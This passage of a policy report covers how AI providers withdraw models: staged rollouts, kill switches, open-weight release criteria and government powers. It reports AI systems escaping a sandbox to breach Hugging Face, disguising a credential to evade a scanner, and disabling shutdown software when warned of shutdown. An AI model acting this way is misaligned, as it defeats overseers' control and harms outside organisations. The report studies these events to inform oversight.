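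Showing that the new version is worse than the old one takes even more data. Suppose the old version makes a certain error once in 10,000 requests and the new version makes it twice in 10,000. With two equal groups, the bank needs about 235,000 requests in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The new version takes more than three weeks to receive that many requests at 1% of traffic, but less than three days at 10%. Errors often cluster in particular accounts, which increases the number of requests needed.

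Deliberate misuse doesn't follow this pattern, because attacks aren't randomly distributed among requests, so three days without an incident at 1% are poor evidence about it. If 20 of the bank's million customers are skilled attackers and the bank picks 1% of customers at random, there is an 82% chance that it picks none of the 20. An attacker who does get the new version may keep a working method secret until everyone has it. Once someone shares the method, attempts can go from zero to thousands in a day.

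### Five ways to withdraw access

A provider of a hosted system can respond to a problem with measures that range from a small restriction to a complete stop.

| Measure | Suitable problem | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Suspicious volume, or a fault that heavy use makes worse | The fault continues at a lower rate |
| Disabled tool | Harmful actions through one tool, such as sending email | Some tasks stop halfway |
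| Suspended accounts | Misuse by identifiable customers | Innocent people who share the account lose access |
| Rollback | A new version that is worse than the old one | The old version's faults return |
| Full shutdown | Serious harm and no safe version to return to | Everyone loses the service |

A provider should normally use the mildest measure that will reliably stop the harm. If the provider doesn't yet understand the cause, starting with a stronger measure and relaxing it later is safer. For example, if an agent is deleting customers' files, the provider can immediately disable the agent's file access and then investigate.

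A rollback changes which version answers the next request, but it doesn't undo what the new version has already done. If a bank's chatbot has sent money to the wrong account, someone still has to recover the money. Engineers should make sure the old version can read any conversations the new one has saved.

For a full shutdown, the provider needs a control that doesn't rely on the program to stop itself. OpenAI announced such a control, called Control Room, for its research systems on 9 November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identifier, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing more output. When someone cancels the job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. CIOL's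 *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may keep running, but can get nothing more from the model through the controlled system.

If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. This rule suits research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time, but it would be riskier for a product that a hospital ward depends on. OpenAI's public services use separate systems for taking models down.

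### Triggers and rehearsals

Control Room would have addressed only part of what went wrong on 20 September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued until staff shut it down by hand, about two and a half hours later according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Most of the delay came after the alert, and a 35-second switch helps only after someone decides to use it.

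Setting a trigger in advance allows people to make that decision before an emergency. The trigger should specify the measurement, the level, the period and the action. OpenAI's September guidelines take this approach for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that an urgent alert would reach a person on call and automatically pause the training run. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

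A trigger that is too sensitive causes false alarms. Suppose the bank's chatbot averages 10 errors of a certain kind a day in 100,000 requests. A trigger of 15 errors in a day will go off by chance about once every 12 days, but will catch a doubling of the error rate on about 90% of days. A trigger of 20 gives a false alarm less than once in nine months, but catches the doubling on only about 53% of days. The bank could use both levels. At 15 errors it would stop expanding the rollout, which causes little disruption, and at 20 it would return customers to the old version. For a severe error, such as showing one customer another's account, a single confirmed case should be enough to switch back.

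The plan should also state what has to change before access returns. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its work on Astra paused until it had moved that work to stricter security controls. A condition like this is better than a date, which can arrive before the repair is finished.

Organisations need to rehearse withdrawal because an automatic stop can fail the first time they use it. The bank could return 1% of its traffic to the old version every month and time the process from the alert to the last affected customer. Some rehearsals should start with an ambiguous alert, so that staff practise deciding whether to withdraw the release as well as using the controls.

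Replaying an old incident tests less than a rehearsal does. OpenAI ran the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to prevent the break-in, but the replay can't show whether people would have acted on the alert.

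### Customers who depend on the model

Withdrawal can also harm people. If a supplier shuts down the model behind a hospital's discharge assistant, letters to family doctors may be late, and some patients will take the wrong medicine in the meantime. The supplier can't weigh this harm properly unless it knows which customers use the model for urgent work. It can ask customers to register such uses, then warn those customers directly before a shutdown.

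The hospital should also prepare for a shutdown, since a supplier may have to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to the hospital, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after a government order. Doctors need to write some summaries by hand often enough to keep the skill. A second supplier helps only if the hospital has already tested and approved that supplier's model with the hospital's own prompt and filters, because switching to an untested model could replace a known fault with unknown ones.

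Copies hosted by cloud partners complicate withdrawal further. A developer may sell a model through its own endpoint and also let cloud companies run it for their customers. If the developer returns its own users to an earlier version, the faulty one remains available through each partner until that partner withdraws it. Partners may use different version names and filters. A customer whose account the developer has suspended may also be able to open another with a partner.

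The contract should therefore set a maximum time for disabling a version, and the developer should include partners in its rehearsals. The developer also needs a list of the versions that customers have trained further, because these can keep the original's fault under a new name. A partner's copy is still much easier to withdraw than publicly downloaded weights, which the developer can't recall.

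### Should users bear the risk of the test?

OpenAI uses the case of the long-horizon model to argue that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should learn from limited, monitored use before they expand access. The case supports this, because OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the failures, which emerged when staff used the model while few people had access.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but doubts the method. If a developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, gradual exposure can work. If it only patches the latest failure, more capable models will keep finding new ways around their limits, and eventually one of them may do serious damage. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions did address a cause. But forgetfulness doesn't explain why the model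 disguised a credential to get past a scanner that had just blocked it, so the objection still has force.

The other objection is that gradual exposure makes users part of an experiment. OpenAI's staff presumably knew that their model was new and under observation, but the bank's customers in the first 1% probably don't know that they have a different chatbot. If a fault harms one customer in every 10,000 requests, about three people are harmed during the three days at 1%, compared with about 300 if everyone gets the new version at once. This difference is a strong argument for a staged rollout over an immediate release, but it doesn't justify starting one before the bank has finished the tests it can do without customers.

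The calculation works because the harm grows with the number of requests. It doesn't work for a model that can break into another company's systems, since one user with one long task may be enough to cause serious harm, and the victim may be a stranger who never agreed to anything. Developers have to test for such dangers with the model isolated, and keep it isolated until they have strong evidence that it will respect its limits. For ordinary faults, a bank can reduce the burden on its first users by telling them that the chatbot is new, asking a person to confirm any payment it proposes, and promising to repay losses it causes. Using only volunteers would be fairer still, but volunteers tend to be confident with technology, so the bank might miss mistakes that affect less confident customers.

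## When should a model's weights be offered for download?

Tightening limits, suspending accounts and rolling back a model have no effect on downloaded copies, so a decision to publish weights has to account for whatever people may do with the model for years afterwards.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been released when people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The model's distributor eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

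Being able to withdraw a model can reduce the expected loss from releasing it. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its model will cause $1 billion of damage a year. If it hosts the model and switches it off after a month of damage, the expected loss is about $4 million (0.05 × $1 billion ÷ 12). If it publishes the weights and the damage lasts five years, the expected loss is $250 million, or 60 times as much. Hosting loses much of this advantage if nobody notices the damage.

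### Testing what other people could make of the model

Tests of a hosted model can be misleading about the downloadable version. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through its public API. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned that it was about to be shut down. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. A hosting company can add that instruction to every request, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about how downloaded copies will behave.

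Testing a model without its hosted filters and instructions is still not a complete test, because a short period of further training can undo its tendency to refuse requests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous deliberate retraining could make them. They trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks, then compared it with other companies' open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. The retrained model did worse than o3. In biology it did slightly better than existing open models, but OpenAI judged the gain too small to advance the frontier substantially.

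This is much better evidence than a test of the original model's refusals, but it depends on the training methods and effort of OpenAI's researchers in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues point out that advanced models' abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and the systems around them, all of which others can improve after a download. Suppose a retrained model scores 70 on a test where 100 marks serious danger, and better techniques raise its score by 15% a year. It would reach about 93 after two years and pass 100 during the third. A company hosting the model could add safeguards as the score rose, but a company publishing the weights needs a large enough margin when it releases them.

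### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company assesses downloads separately from its website and API, and gives a model a separate level in each risk area.

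The levels depend on how a model compares with the strongest downloadable models and with the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. The fullest press account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* by 程 (2026), a reporter for the technology site Zhidongxi.

| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
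| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; committee approval. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same analysis must find a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally; committee approval |

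If a model poses little risk of manipulation but could enable dangerous cyberattacks, DeepSeek can't publish only the safe part, because the weights are a single file. The highest risk level in any area should therefore decide whether the weights are released. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

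DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, The Beijing News, 2026) reports that the company repeats the tests without its hosted safeguards for any model it plans to publish. Testing inclination is useful for a hosted model, whose behaviour DeepSeek controls, but much less useful for a download, because a malicious user can retrain the model to comply. Testing without hosted safeguards is also weaker than OpenAI's deliberate retraining, since it leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

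DeepSeek's internal ethics committee must approve downloads at L2 and above. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. The members bring different kinds of knowledge to the decision, but all the teams belong to a company that benefits from the release.

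DeepSeek has also promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, including a summary of the test results and the reasons for the decision. Outsiders could use those reasons to question a release, but they will find it hard to assess a safety margin that DeepSeek records only internally. 程 notes that how to quantify that margin is still an open problem.

### What other developers have promised

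DeepSeek's new policy is more specific than its earlier commitments. In December 2024, it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared to similar pledges by developers worldwide. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek was testing for severe risks internally, but that Chinese companies didn't announce such results. In December 2025, Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2. By November 2026, DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to assess a later model, and Concordia AI published the assessment.

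One company's restraint has a limited effect when others can publish similar models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek's policy appeared, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released another open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. A model this small may well be harmless, but DeepSeek's committee has no authority over its release.

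In the United States, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) introduced a framework for weighing severe risks in release decisions, while arguing that free access to powerful models encourages competition. The framework's original version ruled out releasing a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. DeepSeek's levels instead begin with a comparison with rivals. The French developer Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, which Meta refused to do. The Code's reporting duties for the most advanced models also apply to downloadable ones.

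### How much risk does one more download add?

Developers often defend releasing a model's weights by arguing that the marginal risk is low because similar models are already available. To check this, a developer has to specify a user and a harm, such as a novice trying to break into a company's network, and compare what that user could achieve with the new model and with the best open model already available. Testers must modify both models in the same way. If they remove the refusals from the old model but not from the new one, they will underestimate the increase in risk.

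The number of people who can run the model also matters. Suppose 1,000 malicious people have the equipment to run the existing model and 2% of them succeed, causing 20 incidents. A new model is no more capable but runs on an ordinary laptop, so 10,000 malicious people can use it. If 2% of them succeed, there are 200 incidents. DeepSeek's levels rest on comparisons of models' abilities, which would show no increase here, so they could miss this kind of risk in a small, cheap model.

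The developer should also consider when a comparable model would have appeared anyway. Suppose a company with a leading closed model publishes its weights, and misuse causes 12 serious incidents a year. If open models would have matched it in four months, the release adds about four incidents. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by six months to a year, which would raise that number to between six and 12. A short lag therefore makes each release look less harmful, and it also gives defenders less time to prepare if the company withholds the weights.

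But the lag depends partly on developers' decisions to publish. It stays short if each of them publishes because a rival soon will, and it would grow if the strongest open developers all waited. The average lag in general ability may also not match the lag for a particular danger. Open models could be four months behind in programming and two years behind in biology. And four months is long enough for someone to cause irreversible harm, such as by releasing a dangerous virus.

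Each release raises the baseline for comparison. The invented scores below show how this affects DeepSeek's levels if open models stay exactly four months behind closed ones.

| Month | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level of a model that scores 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| May | 70 | 80 | L2 |
| September | 80 | 90 | L1 |

The model that scores 75 is equally dangerous in all three months, yet DeepSeek's conditions for publishing it become weaker. This is partly reasonable, because by September the public can already download a stronger model, and withholding this one would protect few people. The main responsibility lies with whoever first publishes a model at a new level of ability, and the stricter conditions at L2 and L3 apply to exactly those releases.

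But small increases in risk can still add up. DeepSeek records the cumulative contribution to risk as well as the marginal one, which could reveal such a buildup. Its red lines could stop the buildup if the company keeps them fixed and checks every release against them, including L1 releases.

### What can gates, licences and delays enforce?

Developers have several options between permanent hosting and an immediate public download.

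| Option | What the developer can enforce | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Who receives a copy from the developer | Whether recipients pass copies on |
| Licence | Use by companies that a court can reach | Anonymous users and many users abroad |
| Delayed release | The date of publication | Anything people do after that date |
| Hosting first | Access and safeguards during the hosted period | Use of the weights once they are public |

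A gated download requires people to identify themselves or accept conditions before they receive the file. Meta offered its first Llama model this way to approved researchers in February 2023, but a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. A gate is more useful for a handful of laboratories with good security than for thousands of applicants. If each recipient is 99.9% likely to keep the file private, the chance that none of 1,000 recipients leaks it is about 37%, compared with 99% for ten.

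Licences are useful because many people use open models through a hosting company. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in a week on one platform, OpenRouter. A licence could require commercial hosts to keep filters on and block abusive customers, but a determined attacker would ignore it and use a private copy. DeepSeek says its licence and terms of use cover the harms in its policy. This gives it grounds to act against a company that breaks them, but it would have to find out about the breach and be willing to sue.

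Delaying release is useful if a model can find flaws in widely used software, because the developer can ask maintainers to fix them before it publishes the weights. The developer should then wait for those fixes rather than release on a set date. A delay does little against a danger for which no defence is available.

Hosting a model before releasing its weights gives the developer evidence from real use and a chance to correct mistakes. The developer can also look for attempted misuse and add the methods it finds to its tests of the downloadable version. But seeing little misuse on the hosted service doesn't prove that the weights are safe, because attackers who know a download is coming may wait for it. Hosting first is therefore best for discovering ordinary faults and unexpected abilities.

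Ideally, a developer would release weights that lack the most dangerous abilities. DeepSeek filters its training data, which could help if it keeps the model from learning the most harmful material. Teaching the model that material later takes more work than undoing a trained refusal. Someone could still supply the missing knowledge through further training or a search tool, so the developer would need to test how much effort that takes.

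### What people lose without downloads

The case for publishing weights is strong for most models. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' notes on site and prevent a supplier from suddenly changing the model. It could also keep using the model if a foreign government ordered the supplier to cut off access. But it has to buy the equipment and secure the endpoint itself, and the owners of thousands of exposed servers failed to secure theirs.

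Open weights help researchers too. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive said that closed systems limit outsiders' access to a model's internal workings, while open weights allow more scrutiny. This argument is sound, although Fangcun didn't need the weights for its own tests of DeepSeek, which used the public API. Researchers do need them to study how a model produces an answer, or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. For the riskiest models, vetted researchers could do some of this work on the developer's own machines.

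DeepSeek argues that open models also provide defensive tools that people can adapt, and reduce dependence on any single supplier. A volunteer who maintains free software could use an open model to check code without applying to a trusted access programme. Open models also increase competition, since a company can't charge much for a service if customers can run an equally good model themselves. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that by December 2025, Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with or overtaken those developed elsewhere. So if American developers withhold their weights, many users may choose Chinese models instead of closed American ones.

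Not all of these benefits require the most capable model to be downloadable. A hospital can draft letters with a model well below the frontier, and a university can learn a good deal about how models work internally from an older one. Competition and cyber defence depend more on having a recent model, so a long delay would reduce those benefits more. Stricter rules for the few models that could cause severe harm would preserve most of the benefits, as long as developers don't apply the same rules to every small release.

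### The case for safeguards before an irreversible release

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten critical gaps in the UK's rules. The committee observes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, which are difficult to control once released. Because these models are cheap and easy to adopt, they could become widely embedded in the British economy. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee also heard evidence that some models cannot be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied and distributed.

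The committee wants a regulator that could require independent checks, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Suspending a service is too late after the weights have been downloaded, so for open weights the regulator would have to rely on its other powers. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the MPs found that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

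A rule of this kind could do harm if it required strict review of every model. A regulator that took six months to approve a small translation model would hold back universities and start-ups for almost no gain in safety. A more reasonable rule would require an independent test of a deliberately modified version of a model only when the model approaches a dangerous level of ability or clearly exceeds the open models already available.

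The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, develop most of the leading models, both open and closed. This limits what Britain can achieve alone. A British regulator could stop a London company from publishing weights, and perhaps stop British firms from hosting a foreign model, but it couldn't prevent a developer in China from posting the file or a person in Leeds from downloading it.

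## What can governments require before a release?

No British authority can currently forbid a developer from releasing a frontier model, which is why the Commons committee wants a new regulator. Elsewhere, government powers over releases range from very weak to very strong.

A duty to document requires a developer to record or publish information, such as a risk assessment, but the developer can release the model whatever the assessment found. A right to test allows officials, or experts they appoint, to examine the model themselves. An authority with the power to restrict can order a company to delay, limit or withdraw a particular model. Under a licensing system, nobody may release a model until the authority has approved it.

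Governments can keep a model off the market by requiring a licence or by using a power to restrict it. If officials do not act, for instance because they are too busy to read the file, the developer cannot release a model that needs a licence but can release one that officials merely have the power to restrict.

In early December 2026, the position for frontier models was as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Duty to document | Right to test | Power to restrict | Licence to release |
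|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission | No |
| United States, federal | No general duty | Only if the developer agrees | No general power, but officials have used export controls | No |
| California | Yes | No, though a new law sets up private verifiers | Proposed | No |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | No | No general power | No |
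| Illinois | Yes, under SB 315 | Annual audits | No general power | No |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier models | Only if the developer agrees | Proposed | No |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training.

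Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they place the model on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company supplies an interim report. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the Model Report, so a company can submit it and release the model on the same day.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

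The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In a November interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of investigations as a possible later step, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the October questions as an investigation.

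Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the companies' first answers when it sent both more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, in which case a duty to report gives officials little protection.

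*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act gives the Commission authority over these incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model enters the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official replied that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even on this reading, the Commission would gain its powers only after the escape, too late to stop a badly isolated test from starting.

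Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. As of the latest reports, the Commission was still asking the two companies questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to support full enforcement.

On 2 December the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Officials can enforce this ban without assessing how capable a model is, because the law prohibits the use itself.

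### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers do not have to wait for a response from the state before releasing a model.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), defends this approach. Lawmakers may lock in poor rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 tries to reduce this problem by requiring companies to disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules later. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it assumes the state will get the evidence before the worst accident happens. The report itself says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

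SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits. An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than a single release. A developer that releases a new model every two months may release six between audits.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both.

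On 18 November, a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended much stricter requirements. Developers would have to submit to independent tests during training, development and deployment, and show that they can shut their models down. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

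The panel also suggested that the state, rather than the developer, could assign auditors to each evaluation. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which decide whether to invite them back. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure, but officials would need to know which auditors are competent to test for which dangers.

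These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. In the same week as the panel's report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can compensate victims and make companies more careful, but it begins after the harm has occurred.

### Washington's voluntary system

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

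A developer that takes part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. The public may wait longer, because this limited release comes first. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners.

The order covers only advanced cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Officials can ask to test a model, but the order does not give them the power to require it.

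Some people in the industry doubted that the system would stay voluntary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the final text a minor win for technology companies because it cut the access period from 90 days to 30, but says that fears of a later mandatory system remained. The law firm Skadden likewise advised in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

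Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may improve how companies make their own decisions, but it gives officials no legal power to stop a release.

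### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. No law required OpenAI to agree, and the agencies still had until 1 August to design the framework in the June order.

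Accounts differ on how much control officials had. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Officials could raise concerns about a list of customers they were given, but the power to approve each customer would also let them shut out a company without giving a reason.

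The government argued that early access would let it find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before many people had the model. OpenAI accepted the short delay as the best route to a wide release within weeks. But it argued that such a process shouldn't become permanent, because it keeps good tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

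OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. The delay was short, and a government that starts testing only after launch may find a serious flaw too late. Altman's objection to officials choosing customers is stronger than an objection to the delay, because a government can test a model without deciding which companies may buy it.

OpenAI may also have felt pressure to agree to the request, because the government had used a legal order against its main rival two weeks earlier.

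### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the same California office. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

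The directive applied only to some users, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying at once. A valid credential doesn't reveal a user's nationality, and Greenberg Traurig notes that requests can also reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents.

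The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

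Anthropic argued that a narrow weakness of this kind didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can yet prevent every such weakness. The argument is persuasive if the weakness was that narrow. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and it had seen only the report it believed had prompted the order. The government may have had other evidence. Without a written explanation, Anthropic couldn't properly answer the government's case, and outsiders couldn't judge it.

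On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 too. Mythos returned first although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the underlying model, because Anthropic could vet a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

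In late June, Reuters described Anthropic as still in a legal and regulatory battle with the government. Such a dispute makes a secret decision harder to trust, because outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. It doesn't show that the order was improper.

### What the Commons committee wants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this doesn't guarantee that AISI will get access to a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer considers it safe.

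The committee's *Guardrails for growth* calls for mandatory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before a high-risk system is deployed. Developers would have to support their safety claims with evidence, so a regulator with few staff wouldn't have to discover every danger itself. They would also have to give outside evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require another assessment.

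The new regulator would be able to stop high-risk training and tests as well as releases, the Society for Computers & Law reports. Models have already attacked outsiders during this pre-release stage, which the EU's law may not cover.

The committee also wants to divide the work. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Researchers at a company may speak more openly to AISI if it is separate from the regulator and can't fine the company. Much would still depend on which systems ministers classify as high-risk, because the regulator would miss dangerous models if the class were too narrow and spend its time on harmless ones if it were too broad.

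The government had not adopted this plan by early December. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Burnham also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The committee supports international rules but says ministers shouldn't delay safeguards at home while they negotiate.

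### Should a government be able to stop a release?

The main argument for giving governments authority over releases is that the people who profit from a release are not the same people who may be harmed by it. Even a company that follows its own release rules perfectly has chosen how much risk other people must bear. Officials may also have secret intelligence about attackers, and can compare models from several companies.

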